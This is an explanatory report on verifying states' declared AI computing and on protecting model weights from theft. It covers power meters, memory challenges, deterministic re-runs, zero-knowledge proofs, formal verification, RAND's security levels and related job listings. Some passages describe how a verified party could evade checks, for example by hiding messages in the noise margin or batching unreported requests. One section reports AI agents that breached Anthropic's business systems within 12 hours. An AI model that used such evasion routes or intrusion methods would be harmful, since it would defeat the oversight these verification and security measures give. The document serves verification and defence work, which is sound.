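Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. An engineer can use regular readings from a meter on the supply cable to estimate how much computing the machines could have done. If A has declared much less work than that, B has reason to ask what else the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues say this estimate requires good models of how efficiently a given cluster can run a given task and how much power it should draw. An electronics engineer can build an accurate meter without knowing any of this, so the meter's designer has to work with someone who understands AI workloads.

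Power readings are coarse, which *AViD Workshop 2026* treats as a possible advantage because they reveal less about A's secrets. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp presented early work at the workshop on using power measurements to tell broad types of AI work apart. A faster, more precise meter would probably distinguish more types, but it might also reveal more than A is willing to share, so the most sensitive meter may not be the best choice.

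At the same workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a way to check the contents of a machine's memory, meant to avoid replacing or modifying data-centre hardware. It would use either timed questions about what the memory holds or cryptographic proof that the machine has erased it.

Cankaya's draft describes how a check of this kind could work. B fills all of a machine's memory with random data, which A cannot compress, and then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations within a strict time limit. If A has kept 5 per cent of the memory for a hidden model, it has no room for that share of B's data, so each request has a 5 per cent chance of exposing A. As with sampling records, 100 requests give B a 99.4 per cent chance of finding out.

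This calculation assumes that A cannot fetch the missing data from somewhere else in time. A machine can read its own working memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, at least ten times as long. A device close to the memory should be able to detect the difference. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device elsewhere on the network could detect it. Putting a device beside every server would be expensive and would lose some of the convenience that makes Baker's proposal attractive.

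The check also interrupts normal work. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a large group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. The work needs engineers who can reliably measure very short delays and know how data moves between a server's processors, memory and network card.

### What employers ask for

Amodo, a company that hires for verification work, advertised a *Field Specialist* post in June 2026. It asked for a strong grounding in electronic engineering, physics or a similar field, and experience of designing and building hardware. Knowledge of FPGAs, secure enclaves (isolated areas inside a processor) or security chips would strengthen an application. So would a "hacker mindset", which Amodo describes as prototyping quickly, attacking designs effectively and learning by doing.

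Much of the job is deciding what to build. In the first weeks, a new recruit imagines ways that AI development could go wrong, picks a point where someone could intervene, and turns it into a claim about an AI system that a device could check. The recruit then writes a specification and a work plan. The recruit also has to explain technical ideas to funders and policymakers, which many hardware engineers have never had to do.

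Amodo also recruits for narrower roles. Its *AI Verification* general application covers firmware, electrical, software and machine-learning engineers, as well as governance researchers and technical writers. The *Firmware Engineer* vacancy, now closed, was open to applicants from new graduates to principal engineers and offered £40,000 to £75,000. A job board listed it under consumer electronics and medical devices, which suggests an applicant could come from an ordinary electronics job.

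Lucid Computing's *Hardware Engineer* works closer to the AI chip, writing low-level software for attestation and trusted execution, studying the small programs that run on AI chips, and working with chip makers on security designs. The listing is an AI-generated summary and doesn't specify any required experience. Someone who has written drivers or firmware for a chip company would have a clear advantage, while an expert in circuit boards might struggle.

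TamperSec asked for a degree in electrical, electronic or computer engineering and practical experience of circuits or firmware. For the electronic engineer, FPGA programming and secure hardware design were bonuses. The electronic engineer's pay was £45,000 to £65,000 in London or $120,000 to $150,000 in San Francisco. The embedded systems engineer's pay was £50,000 to £70,000 in London or $130,000 to $160,000 in San Francisco. The closing date was 16 March, but no year was given, so these figures may be out of date.

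TamperSec did not list AI knowledge as a qualification for either engineer, and Amodo asked the field specialist only for curiosity about AI and, ideally, some exposure to AI safety, governance or security. A good hardware engineer could probably learn the AI facts needed for most of this work much faster than an AI researcher could learn to design a reliable circuit board.

These employers describe the skills they want but rarely say where applicants should have worked before, so the last column below is inferred from the industries that already use those skills.

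| Trade | Task in AI security or verification | Usual previous employer |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware engineer | Write secure boot, attestation and update code | Chip designer, server maker or maker of embedded devices |
| Hardware security researcher | Look for flaws in chips, taps and enclosures | Chip designer's security team, testing laboratory or university |
| FPGA engineer | Build the circuits that hash traffic and remove hidden signals | Trading firm, network equipment maker or defence supplier |
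| Optical and network engineer | Place taps and splitters without disrupting the data centre | Telecoms company, cloud provider or optical equipment maker |
| Electronic engineer | Design circuit boards, power meters and tamper sensors | Consumer, medical or industrial electronics company |
| Mechanical or materials engineer | Design enclosures that resist opening and still let heat out | Maker of secure payment devices, or aerospace or defence company |
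| Signal-processing engineer | Separate attacks or unusual workloads from noise | Radar, telecoms or scientific instrument company |
| Low-level systems engineer | Connect attestation and memory checks to AI chips | AI chip company or cloud provider |

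## What do cryptographers, proof specialists and machine-learning engineers do?

Cryptographers, proof specialists and machine-learning engineers use evidence from network taps and attestation to judge whether a state did its AI work as declared. A hash stops state A from changing a record later, but A could have recorded something false to begin with. State B can test the record by having the work run again, which depends mainly on machine-learning engineers, or by asking for a cryptographic proof that A did the work as declared. Proof specialists show that the software and circuits that do the checking are free of particular kinds of flaw.

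### Running recorded work again

Suppose B randomly picks one of A's recorded jobs, a question that a customer put to an approved model. The record should contain the question, the answer, the model version and its settings. A computer in the sealed facility confirms that the record matches its hash, then loads the declared model, runs the question again and compares the new answer with the recorded one. If A used a different model, the answers should differ.

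The record also needs a random seed. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually choose each token partly by chance. The software uses the seed, a number, to generate those chance choices, so a re-run with the same seed makes the same ones. Without the seed, a re-run could produce different text and make an honestly reported job look false. Deciding what to log is therefore a task in its own right. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a session in which Anjay Friedman of RAND discussed how to log securely and completely.

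A matching answer can mislead too, because two different models may both answer "yes". In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggests also recording hashes or compressed versions of the model's intermediate results, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Two different models are very unlikely to produce all the same intermediate results.

### Why a re-run can give a different answer

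AI chips round their results, and rounding makes the order of a sum matter. A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format for fractions and large numbers, holds about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, the values it can hold are eight apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

A model adds up thousands of numbers to get each intermediate result, and the chip splits the adding among many small processors. A different split gives a slightly different total. This rarely matters, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may also change.

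The split changes mostly because of other customers' requests. To save time, a provider runs several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The small programs that run on the chip, called kernels, may add numbers in a different order for a batch of three than for a batch of thirty. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab identified this in September 2025 as the main cause of differing answers when a model always picks the highest-scoring token.

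Its engineers rewrote the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They then got identical results from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but with a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent. Another team, SGLang, cut the slowdown to about 34 per cent, which is still a lot for a data centre's owner to accept. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept verification only if it adds less than 10 per cent to costs, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

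In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues try to avoid slowing everything down. Their software generates tokens the fast way, then checks them with a fixed order of operations and replaces any that differ. A provider can limit the checking to requests that need repeatable answers. That option would help little in the two-state example. B chooses its sample after the work is finished, so A would have to make every request repeatable.

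Much of the remaining work is routine. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built to give repeatable answers. Its guidelines require engineers to keep the chip's driver at one exact version and turn off the automatic tuning that picks the fastest kernel. They also forbid atomics, operations in which many processors add to the same total in whatever order they happen to finish. Checking an answer then only requires comparing two files.

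However, B may not own the same chips as A. *Verde* (2025) comes with a library called RepOps that makes different hardware perform operations in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) leaves A's software unchanged and has B simulate how A's chips round, which the paper shows is predictable enough to reproduce exactly. This second approach looks like the best fit for an agreement between rivals, because the extra work is limited to the few jobs that B samples and A's customers notice no difference.

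### Telling honest noise from cheating

A verifier that cannot reproduce answers exactly can still check them statistically. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype meant to work despite differing outputs. The clearest measurements from this line of work are for Token-DiFR, an earlier method that Rinberg developed with Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues.

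Token-DiFR runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and measures how far the provider's tokens differ from the ones the copy would have generated. In an honest run, rounding causes only a few small differences. The researchers tested whether the method could detect that a provider had quantised its model (stored the weights less precisely) to save money. For a model cut to 4 bits per weight, 300 tokens of output were enough to separate honest from altered runs with an AUC above 0.999. Given one honest run and one altered run, the method would rate the altered one as more suspicious over 999 times in 1,000.

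A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the model's intermediate results and performed as well with only two tokens. It also sent 25 to 75 per cent less data than existing methods. But the provider has to save the fingerprints, while Token-DiFR needs only the ordinary output and its seed.

These are strong results for catching a company that cuts corners. A hostile state is harder to catch because it can stay within the margin B allows for honest noise. A could hide messages in that margin, or run an unreported request in the same batch as the declared ones. Statistical checks limit how much A can hide, but B can remove the margin only by requiring an exact match.

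The engineers who do this need to know how large models run, including how the serving software forms batches, which kernel it uses and the order in which that kernel adds numbers. Few cryptographers know this, and many researchers who train models never need to. Learning it doesn't necessarily take a long career, though. Four of the DiFR paper's six authors were fellows of MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers.

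According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it is feasible to prove which version of a model is running with current methods, and doing so would be commercially useful because it would reveal tampering by an insider. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

### How many jobs to check

The sampling formula from the two-state example follows from the chance of missing every violation. If a fraction $f$ of the recorded jobs breaks the rules, $n$ independent random checks all miss with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the chance of catching at least one violation is

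$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ = 0.1 per cent and $n$ = 3,000, this comes to about 95 per cent. As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent confidence takes about $3/f$ checks. B could spread the 3,000 checks over a month by doing 100 a day.

The formula assumes that A recorded every job. Even a large sample of the records can't include work that A never recorded, which is why the taps matter so much. B would also have to count a missing record as a failed check, or A could withhold the records it didn't want B to see.

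It also assumes that a re-run always exposes a violation. If a re-run exposes only a fraction $d$ of them, the chance becomes $1-(1-fd)^n$. If $d$ is one half, 3,000 checks give B a 78 per cent chance, and B needs about 6,000 to get back to 95 per cent. For some violations $d$ is zero. If A uses an approved model to plan a cyberattack, the re-run will match perfectly, so software in the sealed facility has to examine what the job was for. Cankaya considers this kind of misuse the hardest violation to detect.

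False alarms could also let A pass off real cheating as a malfunction. Suppose one honest job in 1,000 fails its re-run because of a rounding difference or a faulty chip. Among 3,000 checks, B should expect about three false alarms, as many as the genuine violations in the example. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system in advance to learn what its typical false alarms look like, and to agree on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to an error or a person.

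If the re-runs are reliable, however, sampling favours the verifier, because B needs to catch only one of A's violations. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only if they expect to get away with it, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary won't cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than what they hope to gain. The argument is weaker if A thinks a few months of secret work would put it permanently ahead, because then there may be no penalty large enough to deter it.

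### Proving a computation without revealing it

Recomputation requires A to put its weights into a facility that B helped to build. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid that. A would publish a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash, and later send B a short file proving, for example, that the committed weights produce a particular output from a particular input. B could check the file on its own computer and would learn nothing else about the weights.

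Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) built ZKTorch, a compiler for such proofs, at the University of Illinois. It breaks an ordinary model into basic operations, proves each with a method suited to it, and combines the proofs. With the compiler, an engineer can convert a model without designing a new proof by hand.

A simple trick shows how checking can be so much easier than computing. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed answer $C$, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers $r$ and see whether

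$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes only three million. If $C$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided that nobody could predict $r$. This check hides nothing, since the verifier needs all three tables. Cryptographers combine shortcuts of this sort with commitments, so that the verifier can check the result without seeing the tables. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which applies such a method to the large Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, a proof about one table of weights can also be reused for later inputs.

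Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), and nearly all the computation goes into producing it. Bing-Jyue Chen, from Daniel Kang's group at Illinois, told the AViD workshop that producing a proof had taken more than 1,000 times as long as running the model, and presented a tenfold improvement on the best earlier system.

Other groups have also made rapid progress. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) produced proofs for about 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about 86 a minute with Google's newer Gemma 3. Checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds. In November, *Sable* (2026) reported using a single graphics card to produce a proof for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights. Proving a job of about 4,000 tokens took 92 seconds, excluding the commitment to the weights, which the prover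 computes once per model, and about 24 minutes of one-time preparation on each machine.

*Sable*'s proof shows that the computation was correct, but it is not yet zero-knowledge. It does not guarantee that the weights stay secret, which is what A wants most. The missing parts use known techniques, so adding them is probably a matter of engineering and some overhead.

Sampling makes even slow proofs practical. If B asks for proofs of only 3,000 jobs, each taking 92 seconds, one graphics card could produce them all in a little over three days. The largest models would need far more computing, but A would be proving only a tiny share of its work. Cankaya still treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup, to replace the sealed facility if they mature. Based on the 2026 figures, that caution looks reasonable for an agreement that has to start soon, but less so for one several years away.

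A proof covers only the statement that someone wrote down. It doesn't show that A ran no other jobs, or that the model is safe. Many systems prove the computation for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and its results can differ slightly from those of the rounded arithmetic the chips performed. The engineers who make answers repeatable are therefore useful here too.

It is harder to prove how a model was trained than how it was used. Researchers have built proofs for single steps of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on proofs of how much computation went into training.

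Building one of these systems takes a cryptographer to design the proof and show that nobody can cheat it, and engineers to make it run fast. They have to work closely together. If one kind of arithmetic takes 60 per cent of the proving time and an engineer makes it ten times faster, the whole proof runs only about 2.2 times faster, because the other 40 per cent takes as long as before. A cryptographer may be able to gain more by redesigning the proof to need less of the slow part.

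Many of the people who can do AI verification have jobs in or near the cryptocurrency industry, which uses short proofs to check transactions. *DeepProve* has ten authors, six of them at Lagrange Labs, a company from that industry, and the others at universities in Illinois and Hong Kong. Researchers from the crypto arm of the investment firm a16z worked on *Verde*. For a cryptographer who already works on proofs, moving to AI verification may mean applying mostly the same skills to a new subject.

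### Proving that a program has no flaw of a given kind

Formal verification covers every possible run of a program, rather than a single run as a zero-knowledge proof does, so it suits the equipment that both states have to rely on. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods, the wider family of techniques that includes formal verification, the gold standard for this kind of assurance.

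Suppose a network device holds a packet of 1,500 bytes, and another machine asks for part of it by giving a starting point and a length. Before replying, the device checks that

$$\text{start} + \text{length} \le 1{,}500$$

The device stores each number in 16 bits, so sums above 65,535 wrap round to start again from zero. An attacker asks for 65,500 bytes starting at position 100. The sum, 65,600, wraps round to 64, so the check passes. The device then sends whatever lies beyond the packet in its memory, which might include a secret key.

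Thousands of ordinary tests could miss this. A proof specialist begins by writing a specification, which requires that whenever the check passes, the true sum of start and length is no greater than the size of the packet. The faulty code does not meet it, so any attempt at a proof will fail and lead the specialist to the flaw. The repaired code first checks that start ≤ size, and then that length ≤ size − start. The first condition keeps the subtraction from going below zero and wrapping round. Adding start to both sides of the second gives start + length ≤ size, as required. A program called a proof assistant checks each step, and the proof covers all 281 trillion combinations of start, length and size.

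The proof doesn't rule out other mistakes, such as sending the right bytes to the wrong machine, unless someone has thought to cover them in the specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that sells formal verification, treats the missing specification as the hard part of the job. Most software has never had one, so the specialist spends a lot of time asking engineers what their program is supposed to do. Specifying the behavior of a whole AI model is even harder, because nobody can yet write "gives no dangerous answers" as a formula.

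### Where formal verification fits in a data centre

RAND surveyed 23 experts for *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, a June 2026 report. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the question was whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. A survey of that size indicates what specialists think, but attempts to verify real components are a better test of what formal methods can do.

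Small components that guard a boundary are the most promising place to start formal verification. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a building designed to protect models at Security Level 5. The design divides the system into separate areas, uses data diodes (devices that let data through in one direction only) and calls for formally verified rules for passing data between areas. It limits each critical component to the few functions it needs, which also keeps the proofs manageable. The resulting data centre is less convenient because its connections are limited and staff cannot easily change its software.

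RAND also conceived and funded a trial on widely used software. In Galois' *High Voltage*, Galois and its partner Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of Linux that encrypts network connections. They hope to show that AI can cut such work from person-years to person-days. AI tools have already produced proofs on a larger scale. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

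The software that serves a model to its users is a bigger target. Keystone, a project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), aims to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. It involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, with funding from the British research agency ARIA. One concern is keeping customers isolated from one another, since they often share a chip and a flaw could let one see another's questions.

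*Vosti* (2026) addresses the problem of differing answers with a system for running language models. Machine-checked proofs show that batch size, scheduling and the reuse of stored results do not change the order in which the chip does its arithmetic for a given request. Its designers chose fixed kernels for each model and type of machine, because proving that two different kernels always round alike would have been much harder. A verifier using such a system would have good reason to treat a mismatch as suspicious, although a faulty chip could still cause one. Building Vosti took people who understand both proofs and how AI chips work, a combination that very few university courses teach.

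## What do the people who protect AI models from theft do?

Most people who protect AI models from theft probably work for the companies that own the models. They control who and what can access the weights, check new machines before connecting them, watch for intruders and investigate suspicious behaviour by colleagues. A much smaller group, partly outside the companies, works on defences that nobody can buy yet. How much protection a company needs depends on who is trying to steal from it.

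### Five levels, each defined by an attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by skills and resources, and defined a security level for each. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier companies and six government security specialists.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
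| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic training for staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | A programme to detect insiders, continual test attacks, two independent layers of security |
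| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, but for SL5, RAND asks only that someone could plausibly claim the system would.

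Employees first appear as a threat at SL3. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. Some of the measures also overlap, because an intruder with an employee's stolen password looks much like a disloyal employee.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. A strong defense against one does not make up for a weak defense against another. A company could guard its main copy of the weights perfectly and still have them stolen because a researcher had left a second copy on an ordinary server.

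The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical. The higher levels are best read as informed proposals, since nobody has tested a complete SL5 system against the attackers it is meant to stop.

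### What SL5 would demand

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require. It considers an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft mainly covers measures a company would have to start years in advance.

The building would follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. It would have no windows unless safety codes required them, and people would enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would be banned. Racks holding the most sensitive models would sit in shielded cases that cut the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels).

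The network would have no connection to the outside world. Inside it, separate "weight enclaves" would hold the models that most need protection, and only tested and signed code could run there. Staff could not write and run new code there on the spot, as AI researchers routinely do, so they would experiment in the wider network instead.

Hardware would also cap the rate at which data can leave an enclave. If a model occupies $S$ bits and the cap is $r$ bits a second, copying it out takes at least

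$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. An ordinary 100-gigabit link could carry it out of the enclave in 80 seconds. If outbound traffic were capped at one megabit a second, a figure chosen only as an illustration, the theft would take about 93 days, yet the enclave could still send out 125,000 characters of plain text a second.

Ninety-three days may not be long enough, because RAND found that most advanced hacking groups stay hidden in networks for years. Engineers would have to set a lower cap or catch the intruder sooner, so Thiergart and colleagues also want staff to monitor how the enclave uses its allowance. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps, and some thought they would do little good and seriously disrupt legitimate work. The draft simplifies the problem by focusing on models that do research inside the company. A model that answers customers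 over the internet would have to run outside the enclave.

Training a model across several sites would also be difficult. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible.

Each employee would have one of five grades of access. Only people in the highest grade could enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. Everyone would fill in a form modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and the company would repeat its checks every 13 to 18 months. But a company cannot search government records as an intelligence agency can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be good enough.

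The AI chips would need to protect their data even from the server they sit in. According to the draft, current products do not meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory. A company that wants better chips has to ask while the maker is still designing them.

### The SL5 Task Force and where the companies stand

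The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit that published the draft, was founded in March 2025. It aims to give frontier companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching to that level within six months of deciding to. A core team of engineers and strategists leads a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier description by the nonprofit, gave the number of participants as just over 50.

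Most of those 100 people presumably contribute alongside other jobs. The draft lists six authors and thanks 19 contributors, including the head of security at OpenAI and four people from Anthropic, though the contributors may not endorse every part of it.

The group has since moved from writing to building. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for people seeking a mentor, describes it as a "tech lab" that is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies. The group could use a mock data centre to test whether researchers can get their work done under such restrictions, which it can't learn from a written standard.

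It is hard to tell which level any company has reached. According to Chaver, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to RAND's report. But a policy can name a level as a goal without showing that the company has met it. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart noted that the companies' current levels were not publicly stated anywhere and could only estimate them. This is understandable, since a detailed account of a company's weaknesses would help an attacker.

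OpenAI advertised for a *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* to "eliminate insecure bootstrap patterns", meaning unsafe ways of starting up new machines, in an area where "the architecture is still emerging". A job advertisement is limited evidence, but this one suggests that OpenAI was still building some of its basic protections.

### The jobs inside a frontier company

Infrastructure security engineers control access to the weights. They separate networks, install updates, remove unneeded software and set up alarms for unusual activity. At SL3, they must also let researchers use a model without being able to copy it. A researcher might send the model questions through a narrow software interface that has no command for downloading the weights. With fewer such interfaces, the team can test each one more thoroughly.

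Identity and key management staff decide which people and machines the system should trust. A stolen password is a familiar problem, but a data centre also has thousands of servers, and each must prove that it is the machine it claims to be. The host assurance engineer at OpenAI would build the systems that do this. A new server might go through these steps:

1. Staff check that the delivered hardware and firmware match what the supplier promised.
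2. The server uses attestation to report which firmware it has started.
3. If the report is correct, an internal service issues a certificate, a signed file that ties the server's identity to a cryptographic key.
4. The server can now join the others and receive work.
5. The system keeps checking for changes, and staff investigate any they did not expect.

The master keys that sign the certificates are usually kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. An attacker who could misuse those keys might add a hostile server that every other machine would trust. The engineer also helps respond to incidents. OpenAI wants "deep expertise in at least one relevant domain", such as machine identity, applied cryptography or firmware security, and offers $266,000 to $445,000 plus shares.

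Hardware supply-chain checks begin before a server arrives. OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* role covers the computers the company designs for itself, from the factory until it scraps them. A server sent back to the manufacturer for repair may still hold keys or data, and could return with something added. The engineer also turns security requirements into tests that suppliers must pass before a launch. For future chips, Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of each delivery, for example by trying to load unsigned firmware and confirming that the chip rejects it.

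For that hardware post, OpenAI asks for "7+ years of hands-on experience" or an equivalent record, and pays $230,000 to $385,000 plus shares. For the hardware architect mentioned earlier, it asks for at least ten years in the industry and pays $293,000 to $490,000. TamperSec asked its engineers for much less experience, partly because its posts were less senior, so a recent graduate has a better chance of starting at a small supplier than in these posts at OpenAI.

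Insider-risk investigators look for employees who might steal secrets or help someone else steal them. They combine computer records with information from managers, human resources, lawyers and building security. According to the US government guidance that the SL5 draft builds on, some insider crimes follow non-technical warning signs, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues. The guidance also warns that using personnel records raises privacy concerns, which is one reason to involve lawyers. Most employees who argue with a manager or work at midnight are not stealing secrets, so investigators need to be able to judge people as well as read logs.

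Testers, often called a red team, attack the company's systems with its permission. Their most direct test is to try to steal the model's weights. At security level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team should also test what a disloyal employee could do. At SL4, the testers need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and the company should be able to find software flaws that nobody has reported.

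Companies can buy some of this work. Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to frontier AI companies and governments. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should do next. Writing specifications for top-level red-teaming ranked second for value for money. Irregular employs three of the paper's authors, helped to design the study and, as the paper discloses, could profit from several of its recommendations. RAND used independent reviewers to check for bias, which reduces that concern but doesn't remove it.

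### A recording device at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI's security staff dealt with an audio recorder hidden behind a conference room television. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found it on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that executives used the room, that the recorder's contents were encrypted, and that OpenAI thought someone had installed it about two days earlier.

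The room had no camera, so investigators used footage from elsewhere in the building. The criminal complaint alleges that the footage showed an engineer near the room about six times, and that the engineer had no authority to enter it. The engineer had also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI installed a camera, which the FBI says recorded the engineer returning on 5 October to look behind the television. Security staff then opened an unattended bag and found the engineer's identification and a similar recorder.

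Federal agents arrested the engineer on 9 October. The charge concerns intercepting conversations. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication that they had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty, so the allegations remain unproven.

The recorder could have been valuable even if it captured no model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can give away some methods for improving AI. Encrypting the weights doesn't protect conversations, so a company also needs people who search rooms, examine devices and interview employees.

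The case shows that OpenAI could combine physical security, computer records and device analysis within days. It does not show how many people that took, and OpenAI said it used its own AI models to help trace the device. One discovery also does not show how many devices a search would miss.

### AI agents in Anthropic's business systems

Later that month, Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says the agents used flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Cathedral then told Anthropic what it had found.

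Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said the weights, source code and users' conversations with its Claude models were safe. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

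The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards for security research. Both companies have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

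If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its models worked. The stolen information could still help someone steal a model, because salaries and private messages might show which employees to bribe or impersonate. Preventing this kind of intrusion is mostly ordinary corporate security. Someone has to know which outside applications connect to the company's systems, limit what each can read, and disconnect those nobody needs. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called such connections a huge problem for everyone.

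The intrusion is weak evidence that Anthropic has too few security staff, because even a large team can overlook a flaw in a supplier's software, and a small team can avoid an intrusion by luck. It also suggests that defenders have less time to react than they used to, if AI agents can find a way in within half a day.

### Running defences and inventing new ones

In these two cases, most of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic was operations, meaning the daily running of existing defences. Operations needs many people because it never stops. Even SL2 requires qualified staff to be available at all times. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, even without allowing for holidays, and a frontier company has far more than one system to watch.

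Researchers work on defences that do not yet exist or do not work well enough. Gekker and colleagues' ten top priorities include a tamper-proof module for model weights, a sealed device that would run a model without ever releasing its weights. RAND had recommended developing something similar two years earlier. Thiergart and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, and that chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to smuggle data out.

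Chaver describes security work at frontier companies as "short-term, urgent implementation" and finds that few technical organisations outside those companies turn policy researchers' proposals into working products. The organisations that do this need engineers who understand the whole AI system and people who can attack it as a state would. The organisations also need to know what frontier companies would be willing to install. Someone who has only done research may design a device that no data centre could use, so operations experience helps even people who want to invent something new.

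Employers differ in which of the two kinds of work they do, and some jobs include both. OpenAI's hardware architect would help design secure chips, which is close to research, while the host assurance engineer would both build new systems and respond to incidents. Counting employees therefore cannot cleanly separate the two, and a company may take an engineer off a long-term project whenever something urgent breaks.

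Few people do research in this area, so the same names keep appearing. Vijay Bolina, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, advised on RAND's 2024 report, contributed to the SL5 draft and co-wrote a later agenda, *AI Security Priorities*. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both the RAND report and *AI Security Priorities*.

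## What do policy, standards and arms-control specialists do?

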